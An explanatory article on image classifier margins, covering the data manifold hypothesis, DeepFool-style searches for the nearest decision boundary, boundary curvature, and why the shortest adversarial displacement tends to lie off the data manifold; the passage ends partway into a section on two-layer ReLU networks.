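# The data manifold and the distance to decision boundaries in image classifiers

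## Images as points, the data manifold and the margin

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cats, trucks or handwritten sevens. Most today are deep neural networks, which pass the pixel values through a series of layers, each a simple calculation whose weights training has adjusted to fit example pictures. The margin of a classifier at a given picture is the distance from that picture to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. Researchers measure margins to estimate how well a classifier will do on new pictures, and to find out how small a change can make it misclassify a picture. For neural networks, margins have been disappointing as a way to estimate performance on new pictures. One explanation is that natural images occupy a very thin part of the space of all possible pixel values, and the nearest class change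 usually lies outside that part.

### Pixel space and the decision boundary

Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a picture consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers and can be treated as a single point in a space with 3,072 axes. The number of axes is called the ambient dimension. It is 150,528 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for photographs from the much larger ImageNet collection.

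Distance in this space is normally Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two pictures' values. This matches human judgement of similarity poorly. On a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), adding 0.01 to all 3,072 values moves a picture by 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55. Sliding a scene with sharp edges one pixel to the left can move it much further, though hardly anyone would notice either change.

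A classifier is a function $f$ that takes a point $x$ and returns one score per class, $f_1(x)$ to $f_n(x)$. In neural networks these scores are called logits, and the predicted class is the one with the highest. For the predicted class $i$ and a rival class $j$, the logit difference is $f_i(x) - f_j(x)$, which is positive when $i$ has the higher score and zero when the two scores are equal. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. It divides pixel space into regions with one predicted class each. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) notes that the structure of this boundary entirely determines how the classifier performs.

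Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, defines the margin between classes $i$ and $j$ as the length of the smallest displacement $\delta$ that produces a tie:

$$d_{ij}(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f_i(x+\delta) = f_j(x+\delta).$$

On its own, "margin" means the smallest of these distances over all rivals $j$. A tie between $i$ and $j$ doesn't lie on the decision boundary if a third class $k$ scores higher than both at that point. But $k$ must then have tied with $i$ earlier on the straight line from $x$, so the nearest tie is always on the boundary. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, also set upper and lower limits on the values of $x+\delta$, because pixel values in real images have a fixed range.

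A margin is defined for a single image, so people usually average the margins of many images to get one number for a whole classifier. Mouton and colleagues averaged over 5,000 training images where they had that many, and counted only those that the network classified correctly.

### Input, hidden and output margins

The word "margin" is confusing because papers use it for quantities that behave quite differently, often without specifying which one.

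The distance defined above, measured in pixel space, is the input margin. It is also an unrestricted margin when the search for the nearest tie can go in any direction.

The output margin is the difference between the logit of an image's class and that of the highest-scoring other class. It can be computed without a search, and Mouton considers it the most common meaning of "margin" in the literature. *Neural Expansion* (2026) uses the term this way and also relates the output margin to distance. Its proof starts from an image and moves in one chosen direction until the prediction changes. The distance covered is at least the output margin, less an error term for the curvature of the scores, divided by the combined rate at which the two competing scores change along the way. A large output margin therefore guarantees only a short distance if the scores change steeply. Similarly, multiplying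 all of a classifier's scores by ten makes every output margin ten times larger but leaves the decision boundary and every input margin unchanged.

Each internal layer of a network turns the picture into a new list of numbers, which is a point in a space with its own axes. The hidden margin is the distance from that point to the place where the remaining layers would produce a tie. Intuitively, it measures how well the network has separated the classes by that stage, but its scale is arbitrary. Jiang and colleagues, whose work Mouton reviews, pointed out that one can multiply the weights of one layer by a large constant and divide by the same constant at the next. This changes no prediction, yet it can make the hidden margin in between as large as one likes. To compare hidden margins between networks, one has to choose which layer to use and rescale the margins, typically by the spread of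 the values at that layer. Input margins need neither step, since all networks for the same task share one pixel space.

### The data manifold

MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, shows in the simplest way how data can leave part of pixel space empty. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the ambient dimension is 784. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, describe how the images came about: each digit was scaled to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and then placed so that its centre of mass fell in the middle of the larger square. Ink rarely gets near the corners. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) gives the exact count: 65 of the 784 pixels are zero in every one of the 70,000 images, which means black in the usual white-on-black display. (The frame outside a central 20 by 20 box has 384 pixels, but centring by mass pushes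 lopsided digits into it.)

Each of those 65 pixels is an axis of pixel space along which the data never vary. A classifier still accepts any value there, and its scores may well depend on that value. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) use the constant background pixels of EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, to argue that an image that differs in such a pixel has zero probability under the data distribution, so it should lie at some distance from the set that real digits occupy. If the nearest point on the decision boundary is such an image, the margin is the distance to an image that the data distribution never produces.

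The manifold hypothesis extends this from a few dead pixels to images in general. A manifold is a set that looks, from close up, like flat space of some fixed dimension, just as the surface of the Earth looks like a plane to someone standing on it. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) states the hypothesis as the claim that high-dimensional data often concentrate near manifolds of low dimension. The manifold near which the data concentrate is called the data manifold. Border pixels are the easy case because each empty direction corresponds to a single pixel. Usually the constraint involves many pixels at once. For example, a patch of sky can get brighter or darker, but its pixels must change roughly together.

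Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, call the hypothesis controversial and repeat two observations in its favour from a textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. The first is that every natural image has close neighbours that are also natural images, such as the same image with a different contrast or brightness. The second is that pixels drawn at random hardly ever form a meaningful picture. The second is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that natural images are rare, and a small solid ball in pixel space would be just as rare without being low-dimensional. The first is stronger evidence, especially together with a remark by Jones and Lanners (2026), in *Computing Diffusion Geometry*, that only certain directions of change lead from one natural image to another. Altering the background colour is one such change,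 whereas altering pixels at random just adds noise.

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of independent ways in which the data can vary locally. For artificial images, one can count them. Koulakis and Seibold use dSprites, a set of 64 by 64 grey images of a square, an ellipse or a heart, in which each shape varies only in scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 4, while the ambient dimension is 4,096. For pictures of a real object, the count is less certain. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) describes 698 images of a sculpted face, also 64 by 64, for which the widely accepted figure is 3: two numbers for the camera position and one for the lighting. Ordinary photographs come with no such list of factors, so one has to estimate the dimension from the images themselves. Pope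 and colleagues estimated a few dozen for ImageNet.

The term "manifold" is used loosely here. Jones and Lanners object that a true manifold has the same dimension everywhere and no branching points, and that most real data fail on both counts. Three lines that meet in a Y are one-dimensional but do not form a manifold. A manifold also need not be low-dimensional, since a sphere of dimension 999,999 in a million-dimensional space is one. People usually use the hypothesis to mean that the data have low dimension. Real images also lie near the low-dimensional set rather than exactly on it, as *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) acknowledges before proving its results for the exact case.

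*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports evidence from Brown and colleagues that many common image datasets fit a union of separate manifolds better than a single one, with each class on its own manifold and the manifolds differing in dimension. If that is right, no path through real images leads from one class to another. A perfect classifier's decision boundary could then lie entirely in the gaps between the manifolds, in which case the distance to the boundary along the data would have no finite value.

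### Directions along the manifold and away from it

The tangent space at a point on a manifold contains every direction in which a curve within the manifold can pass through that point. At an image of a heart from dSprites, the tangent space has four dimensions, and the other 4,092 dimensions of pixel space are perpendicular to it. Directions in the tangent space are called on-manifold, and those perpendicular to it are called off-manifold.

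Koulakis and Seibold obtain tangent directions by subtracting the image at a slightly smaller value of one factor from the image at a slightly larger value, then dividing by the difference between the two values. For horizontal position, they subtract an image of a heart slightly to the left from an image of the same heart slightly to the right. Like the image, the result is an array of 4,096 numbers. For an evenly coloured shape, these numbers are zero except around the edges.

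Any small change $\delta$ to an image splits in exactly one way into a tangent part and a perpendicular part, and by Pythagoras the squared lengths add up:

$$\|\delta\|^2 = \|\delta_{\text{tangent}}\|^2 + \|\delta_{\text{perpendicular}}\|^2.$$

This makes it possible to say what share of a change follows the data. The split holds only close to the starting image, because the manifold can curve and a straight line along a tangent direction will eventually leave it. The halfway point between an image of a heart on the left and one of a heart on the right shows two faint hearts, which is not an image in the set. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) notes that a straight blend of two natural images also generally looks noisy or implausible.

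Nobody has a formula for the manifold of photographs, so its directions have to be estimated from the data. The simplest tool is principal component analysis. The first principal component is the direction along which the whole dataset has the greatest variance, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. For MNIST, at least 65 of the 784 components must have zero variance, because 65 pixels have the same value in every image.

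Principal components differ from tangent directions because they form one set of straight axes for the entire dataset, whereas the tangent space changes from image to image. For example, points spread evenly around a circle have intrinsic dimension 1, but principal component analysis gives two components with equal variance and does not show that the circle has only one tangent direction at each point. Mouton and colleagues accept this and describe the leading components as a rough approximation of the underlying manifold.

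### Why researchers measure margins

A classifier generalizes well if it performs well on data it was not trained on. The generalization gap is the difference between its performance on the training set and on an unseen test set, so a network with 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy has a gap of 10 percentage points. Mouton gives several reasons for predicting the gap from the training data and the network alone. It would help in choosing between models, it would be useful when there is too little data to set some aside for testing, and a good predictor might become part of the training objective.

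Margins were a natural candidate because of support vector machines, an older type of classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the closest training examples. The theory linking large margins to good generalization is well understood for these machines. The intuition is that a new example will differ somewhat from the training examples it resembles, and a wide margin leaves room for the difference. Researchers then applied the idea to neural networks. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) lists margins among the classical notions carried over in this way, along with the size of the weights and their distance from their values at the start of training.

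The margin also matters for security. An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that its true class stays the same, but the classifier now gets it wrong. If the margin is 0.5, no change shorter than 0.5 can switch the prediction. If the margin is tiny, an imperceptible change is usually enough. A larger change can alter the true class, and then the result is not an adversarial example. Stutz and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten 5 that an attacker alters until it really is a 6, so the classifier is right to switch.

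The experiments that Mouton reviews do not support the prediction, drawn from support vector machines, that networks with large input margins have high test accuracy. Elsayed and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes the boundary away from the training examples. The margins grew, but accuracy on ordinary test data did not improve significantly. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples, which should also enlarge the input margin, and found that standard test accuracy consistently fell. Comparisons between conventionally trained networks conflict. Su and colleagues compared 18 ImageNet models and found the more accurate ones easier to fool, while Rozsa and colleagues found the opposite across eight models.

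In the most direct test, Mouton and colleagues ranked the 550 networks in a public benchmark by their mean input margin. On most of the eight tasks, the ranking predicted test accuracy poorly, and on some, networks with larger margins tended to be less accurate. Hidden margins from the same networks predicted accuracy better on average, even though they require choosing a layer and rescaling, which input margins do not.

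## Computing the distance to the boundary with no restriction

The unrestricted margin is the length of the shortest displacement that produces a tie. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) points out that finding this displacement is NP-hard, so the time any known exact method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Exact solvers exist for some types of network, but they are too slow for the large ones in common use. Researchers therefore approximate the margin, with methods that range from a single formula to searches that run for days.

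### A first estimate from the gradient

Let $g(x)$ be the logit difference $f_i(x) - f_j(x)$, which is zero at a tie. The gradient $\nabla g(x)$ lists how fast $g$ changes as each pixel value increases. Close to $x$, the logit difference is nearly linear, so for a small displacement $\delta$

$$g(x+\delta) \approx g(x) + \nabla g(x)\cdot\delta.$$

A tie requires the left side to be zero, which gives $\nabla g(x)\cdot\delta = -g(x)$. The dot product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths, so $\|\delta\|$ has to be at least $g(x)/\|\nabla g(x)\|$. A displacement that points straight against the gradient achieves exactly this length. The first-order estimate of the margin is therefore

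$$\hat d(x) = \frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|}.$$

*Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) contains this derivation and notes that the result is exact for a linear classifier, whose gradient is the same everywhere. If there are several rival classes, one computes the estimate for each and keeps the smallest. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the numerator and denominator by ten, so the estimate doesn't change, unlike the output margin. The same formula gives a hidden margin if one takes the gradient with respect to the values at an internal layer.

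Suppose an image had a single pixel and the logit difference were $g(x) = 4 - x^2$. The boundary is at $x = 2$ and $x = -2$, so the true distance from $x = 1$ is 1. The logit difference there is 3 and the slope is $-2$, so the estimate is 3/2 = 1.5. It is too long because the slope gets steeper on the way to the boundary. The estimate can also be too short. If the logit difference were $4/x - 2$, the boundary would again be at 2, but the slope would flatten on the way there, and the estimate from $x = 1$ would be 2/4 = 0.5.

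### DeepFool and its successors

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned the estimate into a search. DeepFool takes the step that would reach the boundary if the network were linear, computes the logit difference and its gradient again at the new point, and repeats:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{g(x_k)}{\|\nabla g(x_k)\|^2}\,\nabla g(x_k).$$

With one pixel, this is Newton's method for finding a zero. In the example with $4 - x^2$, the first step goes from 1 to 2.5, where the logit difference is $-2.25$ and the slope is $-5$. The next step goes back by 2.25/5 = 0.45 to 2.05, and the one after that reaches 2.0006. The distance from the starting point is then 1.0006, very close to the true distance of 1. The original DeepFool stops as soon as the predicted class changes, so it would stop at 2.5 and give a distance of 1.5.

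DeepFool also overshoots the boundary on real networks. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) gradually shortened the displacements that DeepFool found for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A displacement that ended exactly on the boundary would stop changing the class if shortened at all, but most of these kept changing it until they were about 90% of their original length.

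Moving back along the same line easily corrects overshoot, but a wrong direction is harder to correct. The straight line from an image to its nearest boundary point meets the boundary at a right angle, since otherwise another boundary point nearby would be closer. DeepFool does not ensure this. Each step starts from the latest point and uses the gradient there, and, as Croce and Hein observe, nothing biases the search towards the original image.

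An example with two pixels shows that DeepFool can miss the nearest boundary point. Let $g(x,y) = (1-x)(2+y)$ and start from $(0,0)$. The nearest part of the boundary is the line $x = 1$, at a distance of 1. DeepFool's first step leads to $(0.8, -0.4)$, and later steps converge to about $(1, -0.42)$, which is on the boundary but 1.09 from the start. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that DeepFool converges to a point on the boundary if the gradient doesn't change too fast or get too small and a boundary point is near enough. They don't prove that this point is the nearest one.

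Their remedy is an extra projection. If $r$ is the total displacement so far, they replace it with its component along the gradient at the current point:

$$r \leftarrow \frac{r\cdot\nabla g(x_0+r)}{\|\nabla g(x_0+r)\|^2}\,\nabla g(x_0+r).$$

In the two-pixel example, the gradient at $(1, -0.42)$ points along the $x$ axis, so the projection removes the sideways part and leaves $(1, 0)$, the nearest boundary point. For real networks, whose boundaries curve, the method runs DeepFool until the class changes, projects once, and repeats the cycle. On one CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the median distance by about a third, from 0.15 to 0.10, but took 32 gradient computations per image instead of 14. Croce and Hein instead make each step a weighted average of the step from the current point and the step from the original image. Whenever the class changes, their search moves a tenth of the way back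 to the original.

### Upper bounds and lower bounds

Searches like these give only an upper bound on the margin. If a search finds a point with a different predicted class at a distance of 0.15, the margin is at most 0.15, but the search may have missed a nearer point. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepFool as a heuristic that is very effective in practice but not guaranteed to find the smallest change, and Croce and Hein found that the attacks of their day sometimes overestimated the margin drastically. This matters when comparing networks, since a network can appear to have large margins only because its gradients guide the search poorly.

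Certified methods give a lower bound on the margin by proving that no point within some radius of the image has a different class. The simplest proof uses a limit on the slope. If the logit difference can't fall by more than $L$ per unit of distance, it can't reach zero within a distance of $g(x)/L$. In the one-pixel example, the slope of $4 - x^2$ is never steeper than 5 within 1.5 of the starting point, so the margin is at least 3/5 = 0.6. DeepFool's stopping point shows that the margin is at most 1.5, and its true value is 1. For a deep network, the lower bound can be far too small, because $L$ has to hold everywhere in the region and a safe value is often much larger than the slopes around a typical image.

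The first-order estimate uses the slope at a single point, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance. In the two one-pixel examples, the true distance was 1 and the estimates were 1.5 and 0.5.

### More accurate margins do not predict better

Unrestricted margins predict test accuracy poorly, possibly because the margins are approximated badly. Mouton tested this explanation by comparing three ways of computing the margin.

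The method that needed the most computation was a general-purpose constrained optimiser. It searches for the point closest to the image at which the network scores two given classes equally, while keeping pixel values within their allowed limits. It needs a separate run for every rival class. Mouton had used it for an earlier set of experiments, which took 240 processor cores on ten servers, and judged it too slow for the 550 networks of the public benchmark.

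The second was a modified DeepFool. It can step back after crossing the boundary, keeps pixel values within their range, and stops when the distance has settled instead of when the class changes. It takes only a fraction of each step, such as a quarter, before computing the gradient again. Mouton compared it with the constrained optimiser, which was supposed to be the precise baseline, on 500 training images for each of ten networks. With any step fraction below 1, the modified DeepFool found shorter distances than the optimiser, and smaller fractions gave even shorter ones. Both methods ended at points where the classes were extremely close to tied, so the shorter distance is the better answer.

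The third was the first-order estimate, and its errors were irregular. The mean estimate was too large for all ten networks from one task of the benchmark but nearly right for ten networks from another. For individual images, the estimate was accurate when the margin was very small and got worse as the margin grew, as expected, since the slope can change more over a longer path. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary had earlier found that the estimate was consistently too small for larger margins in simpler networks. Evidently, no fixed correction would work for all these cases.

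Errors that differ from network to network could change a ranking, so one would expect the better methods to predict better. Mouton computed the mean margin of each network in the benchmark and scored the resulting rankings in two ways. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 if ranking the networks by margin gives the same order as ranking them by test accuracy, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and $-1$ if one is the reverse of the other. Conditional mutual information measures how much information the margin provides about the generalization gap beyond what the training settings provide. The averages over the eight tasks were as follows.

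| Method | Input margin, rank correlation | Input margin, mutual information | Hidden margin, rank correlation | Hidden margin, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 0.239 | 4.08 | 0.509 | 16.80 |
| Modified DeepFool, full steps | 0.256 | 4.99 | 0.530 | 16.66 |
| Modified DeepFool, quarter steps | 0.188 | 5.70 | 0.525 | 16.05 |

For input margins, the most accurate method has the lowest rank correlation. On one task, using it lowered the correlation from 0.03 to $-0.16$. Mutual information improves with accuracy, but only from 4 to 6, while hidden margins score about 16 regardless of the method. The largest gain in rank correlation that Mouton found for input margins on any task was under 0.1.

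Mouton concludes that measurement noise is not the main reason these margins fail. That seems right, because if error were the main problem, reducing it should have helped more than it did. Some error remains, since even the best of these methods gives only an upper bound, but the shortest distance to the boundary is probably the wrong thing to measure, however accurately one measures it. Two studies from 2026 give a better idea of what an unrestricted search finds.

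### Many directions lead to a nearby boundary

DeepFool and similar methods return one boundary point per image. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, asked how many separate directions lead to a nearby boundary. They used 100 test images from CIFAR-10, ten from each class. For each image, they searched for the shortest displacement that changes the class, then repeatedly for the shortest such displacement perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until they had 50. Every displaced image had to keep its pixel values within the valid range.

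Several earlier studies let pixel values leave the valid range and then clipped them to its limits. Clipping changes a displacement's direction, so perpendicular displacements may not stay perpendicular. Paiton and colleagues checked one such method on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of displacements was still exactly perpendicular after clipping. They avoided the problem by requiring the search itself to keep displacements perpendicular and pixel values in range.

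They did this for two networks of the same design. One had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, meaning its training set included adversarial examples. The accuracies they report at fixed distances give the following numbers of images, out of 100, that had changed class.

| Distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
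|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For every image, all ten directions reach the ordinary network's boundary within a distance of 0.5, which is less than the image would move if every pixel value rose by 0.01. The distance grows mostly over the first few directions and continues to grow slowly after the tenth. According to Paiton and colleagues, the changes to the image become visible at around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network, but only beyond the 50th for the ordinary one.

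The boundary could still be far away between these directions. To check, Paiton and colleagues took the subspace that the directions span, drew 100 random directions in it and searched along each for the boundary. The distance mostly varied smoothly, but in some cases the boundary was much further away between two of the original directions than along either of them. They regard this as evidence against an older idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or come from sharp spikes in the boundary.

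The number of directions also shows that the boundary around a CIFAR-10 image bends. A flat boundary can be reached by going straight towards it, but every direction perpendicular to that one runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. A CIFAR-10 image has only nine rival classes, so if the boundaries with all of them were flat, the search would have found at most nine directions, but it found 50 for every image.

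The search stopped at 50 directions to limit computation, which is fewer than 2% of the 3,072 dimensions of pixel space. It may have missed shorter displacements, so the length of each one it found is an upper bound. For the sampled distances, Paiton and colleagues counted only boundary points with valid pixel values, which in some subspaces left as few as 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network. The boundary probably tends to be farther away in the missing directions, so the averages may make it look closer than it is. On MNIST, where most pixel values are already at a limit, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images.

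### The curvature of the boundary

Paiton and colleagues also measured how strongly the boundary bends. A boundary in 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the boundary. These curvatures are all zero for a flat surface and all $1/r$ for a sphere of radius $r$. Calculating them requires second derivatives of the scores, so the networks had to use a smooth activation function (the simple non-linear function that a network applies between its layers). The measurements cover ten boundary points for each of 50 images.

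Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures, so the boundary bends towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. The boundary was more curved between an image and its adversarial example than between two ordinary test images. It was also more curved within the subspaces the search had found than within random ones. This fits the argument about flat boundaries, because without such curvature the later searches would find no nearby boundary.

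Paiton and colleagues say that their formula corrects errors in earlier work, and they test it on spheres, where the right answer is known. Their results are correct to within rounding. They report average errors for an older formula by Poole and colleagues, such as 0.5 in two dimensions and 0.1 in ten for a sphere of radius 1. These are exactly the errors that would result if the formula returned every true curvature plus one extra value of zero, so at least on spheres it seems to need only a small correction. A formula by Moosavi-Dezfooli had much larger errors, above 100 in some cases.

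Adversarial training moved the boundary further away, as the table shows, and made it flatter. The choice between ordinary and adversarial training mattered much more than the choice between two network designs. Adversarial training also affected which classes were nearby. In the main pair of networks, it spread the first 50 boundary points more evenly over the rival classes for eight of the ten original classes. In a second, larger pair, it did so for only six of the ten, so this effect is less certain than the effects on distance and curvature.

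### How much of pixel space a class occupies

An image of another class is close to the boundary with the class "cat" if it is close to some input that the network classifies as a cat. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) therefore studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with a confidence (the probability computed from its scores) above 0.9. They called this set the network's perceptual manifold for that class. They sampled from it by starting from random noise and following the gradient of the confidence upwards until the confidence passed 0.9.

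They then estimated the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio is the effective number of principal components that carry the samples' variance, and the two-nearest-neighbour method estimates dimension from the distances between each sample and its two closest neighbours. For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the natural images in a class, the participation ratio was about 10 and the nearest-neighbour estimate was about 20. For a standard ImageNet network, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images.

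The samples look like noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and found that the sets for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters have about the same dimension. Since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, they conclude that there are exponentially many inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class but a person would not, which is the "exponential misalignment" of the paper's title.

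A set that extends in nearly all directions should be close to almost any point, and a simple model makes this precise. Suppose the set is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a pixel space with $D$ dimensions, and that both its centre and the starting point $x$ are random points in the cube of valid pixel values. The expected squared distance is then approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

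where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 comes from the fact that two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when one squares the difference. In each of the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, the whole difference remains, which gives the first term. In the other $d$ directions, the starting point is about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts.

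With radii between 6 and 30 and $D$ = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, whereas nearly all the images that Paiton and colleagues tested on an ordinary network changed class within a distance of 0.25. The model may explain why margins shrink as $d$ grows, but not why they are so small.

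Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. As robust accuracy increased, the participation ratio fell, to about 250 for the most robust networks, and the squared distance from random noise to the set rose from near zero to about 600. The distance from natural images closely followed the distance from noise. The samples also changed. In one of the more robust networks (71% robust accuracy), the classes with the lowest participation ratios (between 80 and 140) produced samples that people can recognise as a horse, a dog or a deer.

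Nearest-neighbour estimates of the dimension are lower bounds here, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. The participation ratios for CLIP and the standard ImageNet network were also still rising after a million samples. Strictly, the set has full dimension for every network, including the robust ones, because confidence varies continuously with the pixel values. If an input has a confidence of 0.95, all sufficiently small changes to it keep the confidence above 0.9. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread over the available directions.

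The participation ratio also depends on where the samples start. A million samples of pure random noise with 3,072 values each would have a participation ratio of about 3,060, the same as the standard network's, probably because the search hardly had to move the noise before the network was confident. The dimension and the distance are therefore not independent measurements. When the search moves the samples very little, the distance is small and the participation ratio stays high.

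The comparison between networks is also a correlation. Nobody has lowered the dimension of these sets while keeping everything else about a network the same, and the 18 networks differ in many other ways. For example, robust networks usually give only 60 to 70% confidence to test images they classify correctly, while standard networks often give 95% or more. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes most real images from a robust network's set and puts the edge of the set well past the decision boundary. This alone would make the set smaller and further away for robust networks, so the test can't show how much of the trend comes from the boundary itself.

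## Why the nearest boundary point tends to lie off the manifold

An unrestricted search for the nearest boundary point can end in any direction from an image, including along the data manifold. For a linear classifier, the share of the shortest path that runs along the manifold can be calculated exactly, and it depends only on how the gradient of the logit difference divides between on-manifold and off-manifold directions.

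### Splitting the gradient

Suppose the logit difference $g$ is linear with gradient $w$, and the data lie in a flat subspace. The gradient is the sum of a part $w_{\text{on}}$ along the subspace and a part $w_{\text{off}}$ perpendicular to it. A displacement $\delta$ changes the logit difference by $w\cdot\delta$. If $\delta$ stays within the subspace, its dot product with $w_{\text{off}}$ is zero, so only $w_{\text{on}}$ helps to reach the boundary. The restricted margin is therefore $g/\|w_{\text{on}}\|$, while the unrestricted margin is $g/\|w\|$, and

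$$\frac{\text{restricted margin}}{\text{unrestricted margin}} = \frac{\|w\|}{\|w_{\text{on}}\|} = \sqrt{1+\frac{\|w_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|w_{\text{on}}\|^2}}.$$

The shortest unrestricted displacement runs parallel to $w$, so the fraction of its squared length that lies along the manifold is $\|w_{\text{on}}\|^2/\|w\|^2$. If the gradient is spread evenly over the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image and the manifold has 20 dimensions, this fraction is 20/3,072, or about 0.65%. The restricted margin is then √(3,072/20), or about 12.4, times the unrestricted one.

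The nearest boundary point can lie off the manifold even if the classifier is no more sensitive to each off-manifold direction than to each direction along the manifold, because there are many more off-manifold directions. For even half of the squared length of the step to that point to lie along the manifold, the average squared slope per dimension would have to be about 150 times larger along the manifold than away from it.

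The off-manifold part can also reverse a comparison between two classifiers. Suppose inputs have three coordinates, real data vary only in the first two, and both classifiers have a logit difference of 2 at some input.

| Classifier | Gradient | Unrestricted margin | Restricted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 4) | 0.49 | 2 |
| B | (2, 0, 0.5) | 0.97 | 1 |

Along the data, A's boundary is twice as far away as B's. The unrestricted margin reverses this ranking and makes B look twice as safe as A, because it includes the slopes of 4 and 0.5 along the third coordinate. Those slopes affect no real input, since the third coordinate never changes in real data. If real networks differ in their off-manifold slopes for reasons unrelated to accuracy, this could explain why their unrestricted margins predict accuracy so poorly.

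### Even a random restriction lengthens the distance

A restricted margin is never shorter than the unrestricted one, because restricting the search leaves fewer boundary points to choose from. A long restricted margin is therefore not evidence that the chosen directions follow the data.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much the distance to the boundary grows when the search is restricted to a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional pixel space, chosen independently of the data. Projecting a fixed vector onto such a subspace preserves, on average, a fraction $m/d$ of its squared length. By the formula above, the distance to a linear classifier's boundary should therefore grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/m}$, and they prove that the factor is close to this with high probability when $m$ is large. The result extends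 to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough.

They tested the formula on four networks, one for MNIST, one for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per network and a new random subspace for each image. For subspaces with a quarter of the dimensions, the formula predicts a factor of 2, and the averages were between 2.00 and 2.02. For subspaces with a hundredth of the dimensions, it predicts 10, and the averages were between 10.4 and 11.0.

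Fawzi and colleagues searched for adversarial changes using only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and positions, a subspace with about 1/228 as many dimensions as the full image space. They still found a tiny change that left the image looking the same but made the network misclassify it. The rule for random subspaces predicts that the distance to the boundary in a subspace of this size is only about 15 times the unrestricted distance.

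A restricted margin should be compared with the margin in a random subspace of the same dimension. If every network's gradient were spread evenly across input directions, restricting the search would multiply all the margins by roughly the same number and leave the networks' ranking unchanged. A restriction can improve the ranking only if networks differ in how much of their gradient lies along the data manifold.

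### Weights that training never changes

Real gradients need not be spread evenly, so it matters how training shapes them. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analysed a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons,

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\ w_i\cdot x).$$

The sign of $N(x)$ gives the predicted class, so $N$ serves as the logit difference. The training inputs lie exactly in a linear subspace, which is flat and passes through the origin. Gradient descent trains only the first-layer weight vectors $w_i$, without regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

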